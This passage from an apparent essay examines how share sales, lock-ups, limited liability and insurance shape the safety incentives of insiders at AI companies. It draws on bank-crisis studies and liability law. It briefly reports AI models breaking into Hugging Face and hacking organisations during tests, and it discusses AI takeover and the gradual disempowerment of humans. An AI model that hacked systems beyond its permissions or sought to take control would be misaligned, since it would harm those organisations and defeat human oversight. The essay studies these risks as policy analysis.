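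A fortune's value would depend on how the new rulers treat property. Białkowski and Ronn distinguish regimes such as Pinochet's Chile, where people who stayed out of politics could usually carry on business, from the early Soviet Union, where obedience did not protect owners. An insider could keep her shares, cash and house under a regime like Pinochet's, but could lose all of them under one like the early Soviet Union. If such a regime controlled the whole world, she could not move her money abroad.

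When an insider sells her shares matters most if the rulers take over AI companies but leave other property alone. Nolan identified possible nationalisation as one of the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. If a government took the shares without compensation, an insider who had already sold would keep her money and, as with a company's failure, would have no financial reason to prevent the seizure.

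If a company's leaders seized power, they would not need shares to benefit, because control of the AI would let them take what they wanted. Anthropic's founders would keep their special voting share after selling ordinary ones, so a sale need not reduce their influence over the company. Shares held by employees outside the ruling group would be worth whatever the rulers chose to pay on them.

### Losing influence while property law holds

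People could also lose power slowly, without a coup. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts the common idea that humans will stay in charge by owning the companies and living on the profits. He thinks this is possible but unlikely by default in a competitive AI economy, even if humans own all the capital at the start.

Owners could become richer while becoming less important. Suppose humans own half of the world's capital and AI-run organisations control the other half. Both earn 30% a year, but the humans spend part of their income, so their capital grows at 25%. After fifty years the humans are about 70,000 times richer, but their share of the world's capital has fallen from 50% to 12%.

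L Rudolf L gives a political reason why people might then lose the wealth they had kept. Modern states have needed educated workers and willing soldiers, who could strike or refuse orders. If AI did the work and the fighting, governments would have much less reason to protect people. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that everyone's income would then depend only on politics and law.

Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that people can have power because they can cause destruction, even if the economy no longer needs their work, and that societies could deliberately keep power widely spread. They compare this deliberate effort to exercise, which people took up after machines removed the need for physical labour. But their essay does not show that those who hold power would agree to share it.

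For a long time, this kind of decline would look like success to a shareholder, because shares in AI companies would rise sharply while banknotes and old fixed-rate bonds fell behind. If property law eventually failed, shares and cash could become worthless together. An insider who expected that to happen after her death would have no selfish financial reason to prevent it and would gain from the growth that led to it.

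### Whether capital keeps its value after AI replaces labour

L Rudolf L argues that money will matter more than ever once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can, because money will buy results more easily. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX won by attracting better people. If the best researcher is an AI that anyone can copy, a rich owner can pay for the computers to run it. Many people in the industry disagree and say that money will not matter after AGI. If they are right, an insider has little reason to want a fortune that arrives with AGI.

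Trammell and Patel make a related argument about income. Today a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra machines lose value and raise demand for workers. This helps keep the owners' share of national income at roughly 20% to 40% in rich countries. If robots could do everything workers do, extra machines would stay useful however many there were, and the owners' share would approach 100%.

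Ownership is much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. 42% of Americans own no such shares. Shares in young private AI companies are even more concentrated, and Trammell and Patel expect these companies to gain the most.

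An ordinary house would probably not gain much value, because it produces nothing that an automated economy needs. Most of its price comes from the building or its closeness to other people, not from the land itself. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, though that could rise towards 100% if robots eventually covered the Earth with factories and solar panels. Land may therefore be a poor investment for the next decade or two, even if it eventually benefits the owner's heirs.

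Someone who sells AI shares could still benefit from the boom, and what she buys instead matters more than when she sells. If capital earned 30% a year, $1 million invested in a broad range of companies would grow to $13.8 million in ten years, while the same amount locked in bonds at 2% would grow to only $1.2 million.

Critics question several steps in this argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. He points out that the essay conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. An important assumption here is that courts will still enforce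 shareholders' claims.

Wages could also survive if customers still want people to provide some services. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses services in which a human's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. The journalist Jasmine Sun doubts that demand for such services would support most workers. She writes in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that when her therapist's rate doubled, she stopped going and talked to Claude more instead. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a guess of one in three that within twenty years wages will fall below what a person needs to live, but adds that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

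The harm to poorer people would depend largely on redistribution. L Rudolf L calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double sixteen times before 1% of it could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth, which would take sixteen years at one doubling a year. He doubts that anyone would redistribute much more than it takes to end poverty, since large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse or plagues.

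Trammell and Patel think a democracy could redistribute more easily than today, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. They worry most that owners would move their capital to whichever country taxed it least. In their model, the gap between the richest and everyone else would also widen, because the richest would save more and get better investments. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version, in which AI gives everyone equally good investment advice and all fortunes grow at the same rate, so the ranking of people by wealth stays the same.

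### Escaping the "permanent underclass"

Some people in San Francisco now choose jobs with this debate in mind. Sun (2026) describes the theory in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that people have only a few years to build wealth before AI replaces their labour and leaves everyone stuck at whatever level of wealth they have reached. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told her that this year is a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that people take AI jobs because they expect few other chances to make money, even if they find it distasteful to profit from technology that could kill everyone.

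The phrase is partly a joke. Sun told Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that most people in Silicon Valley probably do not sincerely believe the extreme version, and she has written that most economists do not expect it. But she often hears people in their twenties give it as their reason for taking a job. Moneywise quotes the investor Deedy Das's estimate that about 10,000 employees of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have made well over $20 million each, which shows their colleagues and neighbours what they might miss out on.

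People who repeat the idea sometimes combine two incompatible predictions. One example is an article in To Vima about whether the AI boom is the last chance to get rich before AI makes money essentially worthless. There would be no point in hurrying to get money if it became worthless, so the fear makes sense only if labour loses its value and money does not.

Such a fear could greatly increase the risk someone would accept. Suppose a young engineer has $100,000 in savings and expects to earn another $3 million over her career. A job with equity would leave her with $10 million instead, but it requires her to help with a gamble that might kill everyone. The table shows the largest risk of death she would accept, using the same two forms of utility as the earlier calculations.

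| What she expects if she refuses | Wealth if she refuses | Largest risk, logarithmic | Largest risk, more curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal career | $3.1 million | 17% | 0.2% |
| No wages and no public support | $100,000 | 67% | 9.9% |
| No wages, but support that brings her total to $1 million | $1 million | 33% | 0.9% |

If she believes her wages will vanish, the limit rises about fourfold under logarithmic utility and more than fortyfold under the more curved form. A believable promise of public support removes much of this increase, so governments could make AI staff more cautious by protecting people who have no shares.

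This motive begins before she owns anything and has little to do with when she sells. Selling might even end it, because someone with $10 million in safe investments has already escaped. It would continue if she cared about her rank and not just her comfort, because she would never have enough. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future's wealth to get into AI companies early, take unusual risks and, if they succeed, save almost everything.

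### Letting everyone invest

If more people owned shares in AI companies, fewer would have reason to fear being shut out. In 2025 Bostrom proposed a model called open global investment, in which private companies would develop AGI under the rules of their host government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. In April 2026 an OpenAI paper suggested something similar, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies.

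Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors. Dai thought these people had made extinction more likely and should not be rewarded with extra wealth or influence. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the danger. When Dai objected to Bostrom's plan, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

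Opening investment late does little for equality. Suppose Anthropic later became worth $1.7 trillion without issuing new shares. An investment of $1,000 at the first of those two prices would then be worth $1.7 million, while the same investment at the second would be worth $10,000. New investors would share in future gains, but the founders would keep the gains they had already made.

One respondent to Dai suggested that governments could tax the largest gains, for example with an extra 10% on anything above $1 trillion. This tax would not affect any of Anthropic's founders, whose stakes are each about a fiftieth of that threshold. A lower threshold would include them, but a tax rate close to 100% would amount to confiscation and defeat the plan. The respondent also argued that people who had invested under the existing rules should generally keep what they had earned. Dai's objection is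 stronger when applied to incentives than to past conduct, because anyone now deciding whether to rush can see how well early owners have done.

Another participant warned that investors would lose money whenever they supported rules that hurt the company. Under Bostrom's plan, millions of voters and many governments could face the same conflict of interest. Each would have far less at stake than a founder, but together they might make it harder to pass laws that slow AI development.

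### Disasters that leave survivors

A pandemic or war that AI helped to start might kill hundreds of millions of people without destroying the financial system. The two world wars caused two of the six worst episodes for global shares since 1900, according to *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). The yearbook also reports that shares and bonds had each lost more than 70% after inflation several times, but a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds had never lost more than half. An insider who had swapped her stake for such a mix might keep much of her wealth, while one who still held shares in the company responsible could lose everything.

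Land might not keep its value. A plague leaves more land for each survivor, and after the Black Death rents fell and wages rose in much of Europe. Farmland with its own water could still be valuable if trade broke down, but only to an owner who could defend it or rely on a court to enforce their ownership.

A shelter could improve its owner's chance of survival, which money alone cannot do. Suppose a pathogen kills 90% of people, makes AI shares worthless and cuts what money can buy by nine-tenths. The insider with $1 million in cash and a $44 million stake can keep the stake, sell it, or sell it and spend $5 million on a shelter that raises her chance of survival from 10% to 60%. With logarithmic utility and death assigned a utility of zero, the disaster would lower her expected utility by 8.18 units if she kept the stake, 7.80 if she sold it, and 4.70 if she sold it and bought the shelter.

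The money from the sale barely reduces her reason to prevent the disaster, but the shelter reduces it by about two-fifths. A sale therefore matters mainly if she needs it to pay for the shelter. Anthropic's founders could already pay for one with their cash from the listing. A shelter might be useless against an AI that was trying to kill everyone, since the AI could search for survivors or wait for their supplies to run out.

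### Which outcomes change an insider's motives

The table compares an insider who kept her AI shares with one who sold hers and put the money into savings and a range of other investments.

| Outcome | AI shares | Cash | Land | Shelter | Is the seller better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Useless | No |
| Rulers seize only AI companies | Worthless | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Little use | Yes |
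| Rulers respect no property | Worthless | Worthless unless abroad | Seized | Hiding place at best | Only if her money is out of reach |
| People slowly lose influence | Very valuable until the law fails | Depends on interest rates | Valuable later | Little use | Probably not |
| Most people lose their income | Very valuable | Depends on interest rates | Valuable later | Useful if there is unrest | Probably not |
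| Many die but some survive | Probably low | Buys less | Uncertain | Very valuable | Yes |

The ordinary worry about selling early applies if a takeover seizes only AI companies or a disaster leaves survivors, because a shareholder who sells beforehand can escape part of the harm. If people slowly lose influence, or most of them lose their income, the size of her stake matters more than when she sells. She could be much better off in either case than she is now, so her wealth gives her a reason to welcome these outcomes but not extinction.

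Some insiders think such a world is more likely than one in which AI takes over. In November 2026, days before the listing, the Anthropic safety researcher Tao Lin put the chance of an AI takeover below 50% but said nearly everyone would very likely become unemployable. In *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, Wilkins (2026) suggested that Lin could profit from making the technology sound powerful. Lin may be wrong about jobs, but an insider who believes the forecast has a reason to keep her shares and hope the company succeeds.

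## How liability, scandal and collapse reach the people who hold shares

In a firm-level disaster, an insider who sells before the bad news passes the loss on to the buyer. The loss she avoids depends on how far the price falls, and a share price cannot fall below zero.

### From bad news to a lower share price

A share is worth roughly what investors expect its owner to receive from the company's future profits. A fine or settlement reduces those profits once, but losing customers for good reduces them every year. If the insider with the $44 million stake works at a company worth $1.5 trillion, she owns about 0.003% of it, and each $1 billion the company loses costs her about $29,000.

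In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 each for roughly half a million books. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole amount. In the example, a bill of that size would reduce the company's value by 0.1% and cost the insider $44,000.

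Anthropic had downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022. The settlement was more than the whole company was worth when Wei Dai turned down the chance to invest, but by the time Anthropic settled, investors valued it at about $183 billion. An early employee who had foreseen the lawsuit would still have made far more by keeping her shares than by selling them. The threat of a lawsuit in four years gives people little reason to be careful if they expect their company to grow a hundredfold before then.

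Families have also sued over deaths that they link to chatbots. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases on undisclosed terms. If a company paid $10 million for each of a hundred deaths, or $1 billion in total, the insider in the example would lose $29,000. Such lawsuits could cost shareholders much more if they led to strict rules on who may use chatbots.

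A scandal can cost shareholders more than the fines that follow it. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the accident. Cruise paid about $2 million in fines, but its chief executive resigned and General Motors cut its valuation of Cruise's shares by more than half. A year later General Motors stopped funding the taxis. Staff who had sold shares before the accident got more than twice as much per share as those who sold at the new price.

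Investors care about harm to the public only as far as it affects profits. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Nobody was hurt, but investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The loss was more than sixty times Anthropic's settlement over the books.

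The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was one of several such incidents in 2026. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, according to a headline from ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, Nolan reports, although OpenAI began training a more powerful model on August 28.

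Such a pause could cost shareholders more than a large settlement. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all of those profits by a month lowers a company's value by about 0.8%. In the example, that is $12.5 billion for the company and about $370,000 for the insider. The actual cost of the 2026 incidents is unknown because neither company's shares traded on an exchange at the time. Anthropic still went public a few months later, though buyers might have paid more without the incidents.

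Government sanctions can also lower a share price, sometimes because a company was cautious. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Shareholders faced a loss because their company had refused to do something it considered dangerous, so an insider who wanted a high share price in the short term would have had a reason to give in.

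### Who bears the loss after a sale

Suppose a scandal drives away customers who provide a tenth of the company's profits, and the share price falls by a tenth. The company loses $150 billion of value and the insider loses $4.4 million. If she had sold 90% of her shares beforehand, she would lose $440,000, and the buyers would lose almost $4 million.

American law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks. This rule is easier to enforce against an engineer who sells the day before her company announces a data leak than against one who sells after watching testing standards slip for two years. The law also lets an insider sell under a plan she made before she learned the bad news.

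People who buy shares can sue if the company misled them, but the company or its insurers usually pay. The cost therefore falls on those who own shares at the time, including some of the buyers, while staff who have sold all their shares lose nothing. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing describes rising costs for the insurance that protects directors and officers against such claims.

Detailed warnings make these lawsuits harder to win. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", ABC News reports. Someone who bought shares after reading this would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the problem. The warnings may also lower the price at which insiders can sell, in which case they bear some of the expected loss. But buyers can't learn from a general warning how likely an accident is, and insiders may know much more about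 that.

### When the harm exceeds the company's value

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. If a company worth $1.5 trillion owes $2 trillion to people it has harmed, they can take the whole company, but the remaining $0.5 trillion goes unpaid. They cannot take a shareholder's house or the money she made from selling shares earlier.

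Courts do sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do so unless the owners have abused the company's separate legal status. Victims can also sue an employee for her own wrongdoing, but owning shares does not by itself make her responsible for what the company did.

Limited liability creates a problem because a company can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if they owe more in damages than they have. Any further harm then costs them nothing. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than he would if the harm were $30,000.

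In Shavell's model, someone can reduce the chance of an accident by taking more care. Society does best with the amount of care that minimises

cost of care + chance of an accident × harm

Someone who must pay for any accident, and who is neither drawn to risk nor averse to it, instead minimises

cost of care + chance of an accident × the smaller of harm and assets

An injurer takes as much care as he should until the possible harm exceeds his assets. Beyond that point he takes too little, and if his assets are small enough he takes none. He may also start an activity he should have avoided. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses.

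The table applies this to the insider with a $44 million stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion. It assumes courts make the company pay for all the harm it causes, up to the most it can pay, and that nothing else affects the share price.

| Harm | Loss if she holds every share | Loss if she has sold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $44,000 | $4,400 |
| $0.5 trillion | $14.7 million | $1.5 million |
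| $1.5 trillion | $44 million | $4.4 million |
| $15 trillion | $44 million | $4.4 million |
| Everyone dies | Everything, including her life | Everything, including her life |

Her loss rises with the harm until the harm reaches $1.5 trillion, then stays flat. Selling 90% of her shares cuts her loss by 90% at every level of harm that leaves her alive and her savings intact, but the loss still stops rising at $1.5 trillion. A longer lock-up would therefore make her care more about disasters of every size that the company could survive, without making her care whether the harm was $1.5 trillion or $15 trillion.

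Extinction would make her shares worthless, but so would $1.5 trillion of harm. The world would easily survive a loss of that size, which Americans earn in less than three weeks. Some people argue that owning shares cannot give anyone a reason to prevent extinction. They are right, but it also cannot give anyone a reason to make many lesser disasters less severe.

Fear of death does little to close the gap. If each death counts as $10 million, $15 trillion of harm could mean 1.5 million deaths around the world. A randomly chosen person would have about a one-in-5,500 chance of dying, and avoiding that risk would be worth about $1,800 to someone who values her life at $10 million. A rich insider might value her life at much more, but she might also be much safer than most people. Her fear of dying gives her a strong reason to prevent extinction, but only a weak reason to prevent a disaster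 that kills one person in several thousand.

In practice, the loss rises less steadily than in the table. Many victims never sue, and others cannot prove who harmed them. If the company paid for only half the harm it caused, the flat stretch would begin at $3 trillion. It could also begin much earlier, because a company's market value mostly reflects expected profits, not money it can pay victims. Anthropic raised about $92 billion in its listing. A court order to pay several hundred billion dollars might frighten customers and lenders and ruin a company worth far more.

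Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus describing the risks to everyone other than investors. An ordinary prospectus is not enough for the public, partly because shareholders can lose no more than their stake. They want to know how likely the company is to be ruined, but they have no financial reason to ask how much harm it would do beyond the amount that would ruin it.

### How the liability rule changes the incentive

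Suppose the company has a 1% chance of causing $15 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion precaution would reduce that chance to 0.9%. The precaution would save the public $15 billion on average, so the company should take it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But this company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $1.5 billion. The company would not take the precaution, because it costs more than that.

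Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the court would count the precaution as reasonable care, spending $5 billion on it frees the company from a 1% chance of losing $1.5 trillion, an expected loss of $15 billion. The company now takes the precaution, although it still cannot pay for most of the harm. Shavell also found in his model that the judgment-proof problem is less serious under negligence, because a careful injurer avoids all liability.

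That advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is. Engineers have known for decades how to build a safe boiler, but researchers still disagree about which tests a powerful AI model should pass. If the court set the standard too low, AI companies that met it would owe nothing for accidents that better precautions would have prevented.

Early sales can undo the benefit of the negligence rule. The precaution lowers the company's value by $5 billion, which costs the insider about $147,000. If she holds her shares, the lower risk of liability is worth $440,000 to her, so she supports the precaution. If she is about to sell 90% of her stake to buyers who can see the $5 billion cost but not the danger, she still loses $147,000, because she must sell at a lower price. She gains only $44,000 from the lower risk to the shares she keeps, so she is financially better off if the company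 skips the precaution.

When a company is already close to ruin, its shareholders can gain from a risk that harms the world on average. Suppose the business is worth $1.5 trillion but owes $1.4 trillion in damages, so its shares are worth $0.1 trillion. A rushed release has an even chance of adding $0.5 trillion to the value of the business or causing another $2 trillion of harm. On average, it makes the world $0.75 trillion worse off. But the shares would be worth $0.6 trillion if the release succeeds and nothing if it fails. Their average value therefore triples to $0.3 trillion. Shareholders who could never sell would favour the gamble just as strongly as those who could sell after it.

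### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance could in principle make a company care about harm that it cannot pay for. With a 1% chance of $15 trillion of harm, a fair premium for full cover would be $150 billion. If a $5 billion precaution reduced the risk to 0.9%, the premium would fall to $135 billion, so the company would spend the $5 billion to save $15 billion.

However, companies have little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. In Shavell's example, when someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. For the AI company, the share would be 90%. A government could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers, but a premium of $150 billion could stop the company from operating. This would be the right outcome if its AI were worth less to the world than the expected harm. But if most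 of the benefits went to customers and not to the company, the premium could also stop AI that was worth more than the expected harm.

Compulsory insurance also works badly if insurers cannot tell how careful a company is. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover. If safer operation does not lower its premium, the company has no financial reason to train its staff well once insured. Without insurance, it could at least lose the $200 million. An insurer of AI companies would need to understand test results that the companies' own researchers find hard to interpret.

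Some disasters may also be too large even for the whole insurance industry to cover, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. An insurer that promised to pay $15 trillion and had only $100 billion would be judgment-proof itself, and would have too little reason to check whether the AI company was being careful.

Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses of any size. Under limited liability, however, a customer could not collect more from Anthropic than the company has.

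Another remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude people whose activities would do more good than harm. For example, a company with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $15 trillion of harm creates an expected loss of only $15 million. It could easily pay that amount, but no company has the $15 trillion in assets needed to cover the full harm.

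Shavell's earlier paper also considers safety regulation and criminal penalties, which do not depend on how much a company can pay. Criminal penalties also help with the problem of early selling, because an executive who has sold her shares can still go to prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that she had broken a law, and many of the most dangerous decisions about AI may be legal.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

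Banks offer some of the best evidence on how these incentives work, because they can profit for years from risks that later ruin them. The American investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later. Their chief executives each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. Many commentators concluded from these losses that the executives could not have had a financial reason to take too much risk.

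Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) checked this in *The Wages of Failure* using the banks' official filings. They added up what the top five executives at each bank received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, then compared the total with the value of the executives' holdings at the start of that period. All amounts are in 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
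|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Cash from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what remained after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

The executives made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout the period lost most of their money. Lehman's chief executive received $461 million from selling shares and $62 million in bonuses. Neither bank could make its executives return bonuses when the profits behind them turned into losses.

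Both banks made executives wait five years before they could sell most share awards. But the executives had worked there so long that an old award became available to sell every year. Under this rule, an executive who receives $10 million of shares each year can sell $10 million every year from the sixth year on. She still has about $50 million that she cannot sell, which gives her good reason to care about the future, but she also wants a high share price now.

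AI company staff will be in a similar position once their lock-ups end, because part of their equity vests every month or quarter. Delaying the sale of each award gives new employees a long horizon but does much less for those who have stayed for years. Requiring people to keep a fixed share of all the equity they have received would have a more lasting effect. Bebchuk and colleagues also suggest letting companies take back bonuses if the results that justified them do not last.

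The executives' gains do not prove that they took risks for the money. They would have made much more if their banks had survived, and they kept millions of shares they could have sold in 2007, so they evidently did not expect a collapse. A cautious bank might also have paid them well in those years. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that optimism, not greed, may explain what happened, and show only that the executives' losses do not prove their incentives were good. An Anthropic founder whose $20 billion stake became worthless would likewise still have the $280 million from the listing.

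### Why a large stake did not protect the banks

If early selling was the main problem, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, using 95 American banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman. They measured each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 and followed the bank's results to the end of 2008. The typical chief executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times a year's pay.

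The banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. When the amount a chief executive stood to gain from a rising share price was one standard deviation higher, a common measure of the spread between banks, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less. Its 2008 return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower. Larger bonuses and options, which many people had blamed for the crisis, were not linked to worse results.

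More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of their own shares during the two years, and those who did sell mostly sold small amounts. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although half lost less than about $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives took risks they expected to benefit both their shareholders and themselves.

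This is compatible with the results for Bear Stearns and Lehman because the studies cover different periods. Someone can sell $400 million of shares between 2000 and 2006 and still lose a fortune in 2008 on the rest. The early sales gave executives an interest in short-term results, and the later losses show that few of them knew when the trouble would come. AI insiders may likewise know that their technology is dangerous without knowing when to sell.

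The comparison of banks cannot show that large stakes caused the losses. A boom in risky mortgages may have raised a bank's share price, and thus the value of its chief executive's holdings in 2006, before it ruined the bank. Bold chief executives may also choose to keep more shares. And all the results come from a single crisis, so bad luck with one type of investment could explain much of the pattern.

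Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that AI founders will be careful because they own so much. Shares tie their owner's interests to those of other shareholders, not to the public's. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from a risky loan, while depositors or the government bear part of the loss if it fails. AI shareholders are in a similar position whenever the possible harm exceeds what their company can pay. Making insiders hold their shares longer removes one reason for recklessness, but it may strengthen the reasons they have in common with other shareholders.

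### Bankers who could lose their own wealth

A better test of limited liability would compare people who do the same job but can lose different amounts if their firm fails. Changes in American marriage law made this comparison possible among 19th-century bankers, some of whom were personally liable for part of their bank's losses. Before states reformed the law, a wife's property largely came under her husband's control when they married, so his creditors could often take it. The reforms protected her property, so a banker who married afterwards had less to lose if his bank failed.

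In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880 whose managers had married before or after marital property laws limited newly married bankers' personal liability. The banks whose managers married afterwards borrowed more relative to their own capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

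Suppose two bankers each own $10,000 and each marry a woman with $30,000, one before the reform and one after it. The first family could lose $40,000, and the second only $10,000. Bankers who married later may also have been younger or more ambitious, which could explain part of the difference in their behavior. But Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if the law itself made them less careful.

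This is stronger evidence about incentives than either study of the 2008 crisis, because the bankers did not choose when their state changed the law. It suggests that people take more care when they can lose wealth held outside the company. But the bankers managed small local banks and could see most of the loans they approved. A researcher among thousands at an AI company has much less control over what it does.

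Personal liability could make it matter far less when insiders at AI companies sell their shares. Suppose insiders had to pay for harm in proportion to the shares they held when the company made the dangerous decision, even if they had since sold them. The insider who had sold her $44 million stake would owe $14.7 million after a disaster that cost $0.5 trillion, the same amount she would have lost by keeping the shares.

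Such a rule would do little about larger disasters. After $15 trillion of harm, she would owe $440 million and could pay only about a tenth of it. Anthropic's seven founders together own about $140 billion of shares, less than 1% of that harm, and the shares would probably be worthless by then. Insiders might also refuse to work under the rule, insist that the company insure them, or move their money out of reach, as the New England reforms allowed bankers' families to do.

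## Which safety decisions short-termism can still distort

AI companies seldom make separate decisions about scandal and extinction. Their choices about how long to test a model, how closely to guard it and how much research to fund can affect both dangers. How badly early share sales distort these choices depends mainly on how soon mistakes come to light.

The engineer whose company listed in November 2026 needs about a year to sell everything. If a careless decision made around the listing becomes public within a month, she still has nine-tenths of her vested options and bears most of the loss. The people who bought her shares bear all of the loss if the decision takes two years to become public.

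Anthropic's actual lock-up schedule also releases few shares at first. MarketWatch puts the number of shares under lock-up at about 15.5 billion, and holders can sell only about a tenth of that number by February 2. If a scandal broke before then, they would still hold most of their shares.

### Testing time before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days to examine its model o3. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and found worrying capabilities only after two months. A week of testing would have missed these capabilities. One tester called the new schedule reckless, while Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. He may have been right, since automated tests can fit a lot of work into a week.

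Many faults that rushed tests miss show up soon after release, because millions of customers try things the testers never thought of. An insider under a lock-up would still hold most of her shares then. Rarer faults may take much longer to show up. If a model could help a biologist make a pathogen, the public might find out only when someone tried, perhaps years after the staff who approved the release had sold. Tests for that kind of ability, or for a tendency to deceive the model's operators, also lower the risk of extinction, whereas tests for rude or inaccurate answers mostly protect sales.

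### Protection of users from harm

A chatbot can harm people by flattering them, encouraging a delusion or keeping them talking when they need help. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (steering users against their own interests). Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a recent Google model, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

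Companies are tempted to build chatbots that flatter users because flattered users may come back, so revenue can rise long before anyone sues. The first lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot took more than a year to settle. An insider could sell shares in that time, although the price might fall as soon as reporters covered the story. Of the seven precautions, avoiding flattery probably does the least to prevent extinction, because an AI system could treat every customer well and still be dangerous once it had more power.

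### Security of model weights

Short-termism can still distort decisions about how much to spend on protecting a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A criminal who posted them online would reveal the theft within hours, but a government that wanted to catch up in AI would keep it secret. The company might not find out for years, if ever. Staff who had saved money on security could therefore sell their shares long before the buyers learned about the theft.

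Good security is expensive, and the best may not exist yet. RAND, an American research institute, describes five levels of security, the highest of which aims to stop the world's most capable attackers. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's view that this level is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic used to promise to reach the fourth level, which protects against theft by states, once its models became more capable. It now only recommends that level for the whole industry, though it has kept its existing protections.

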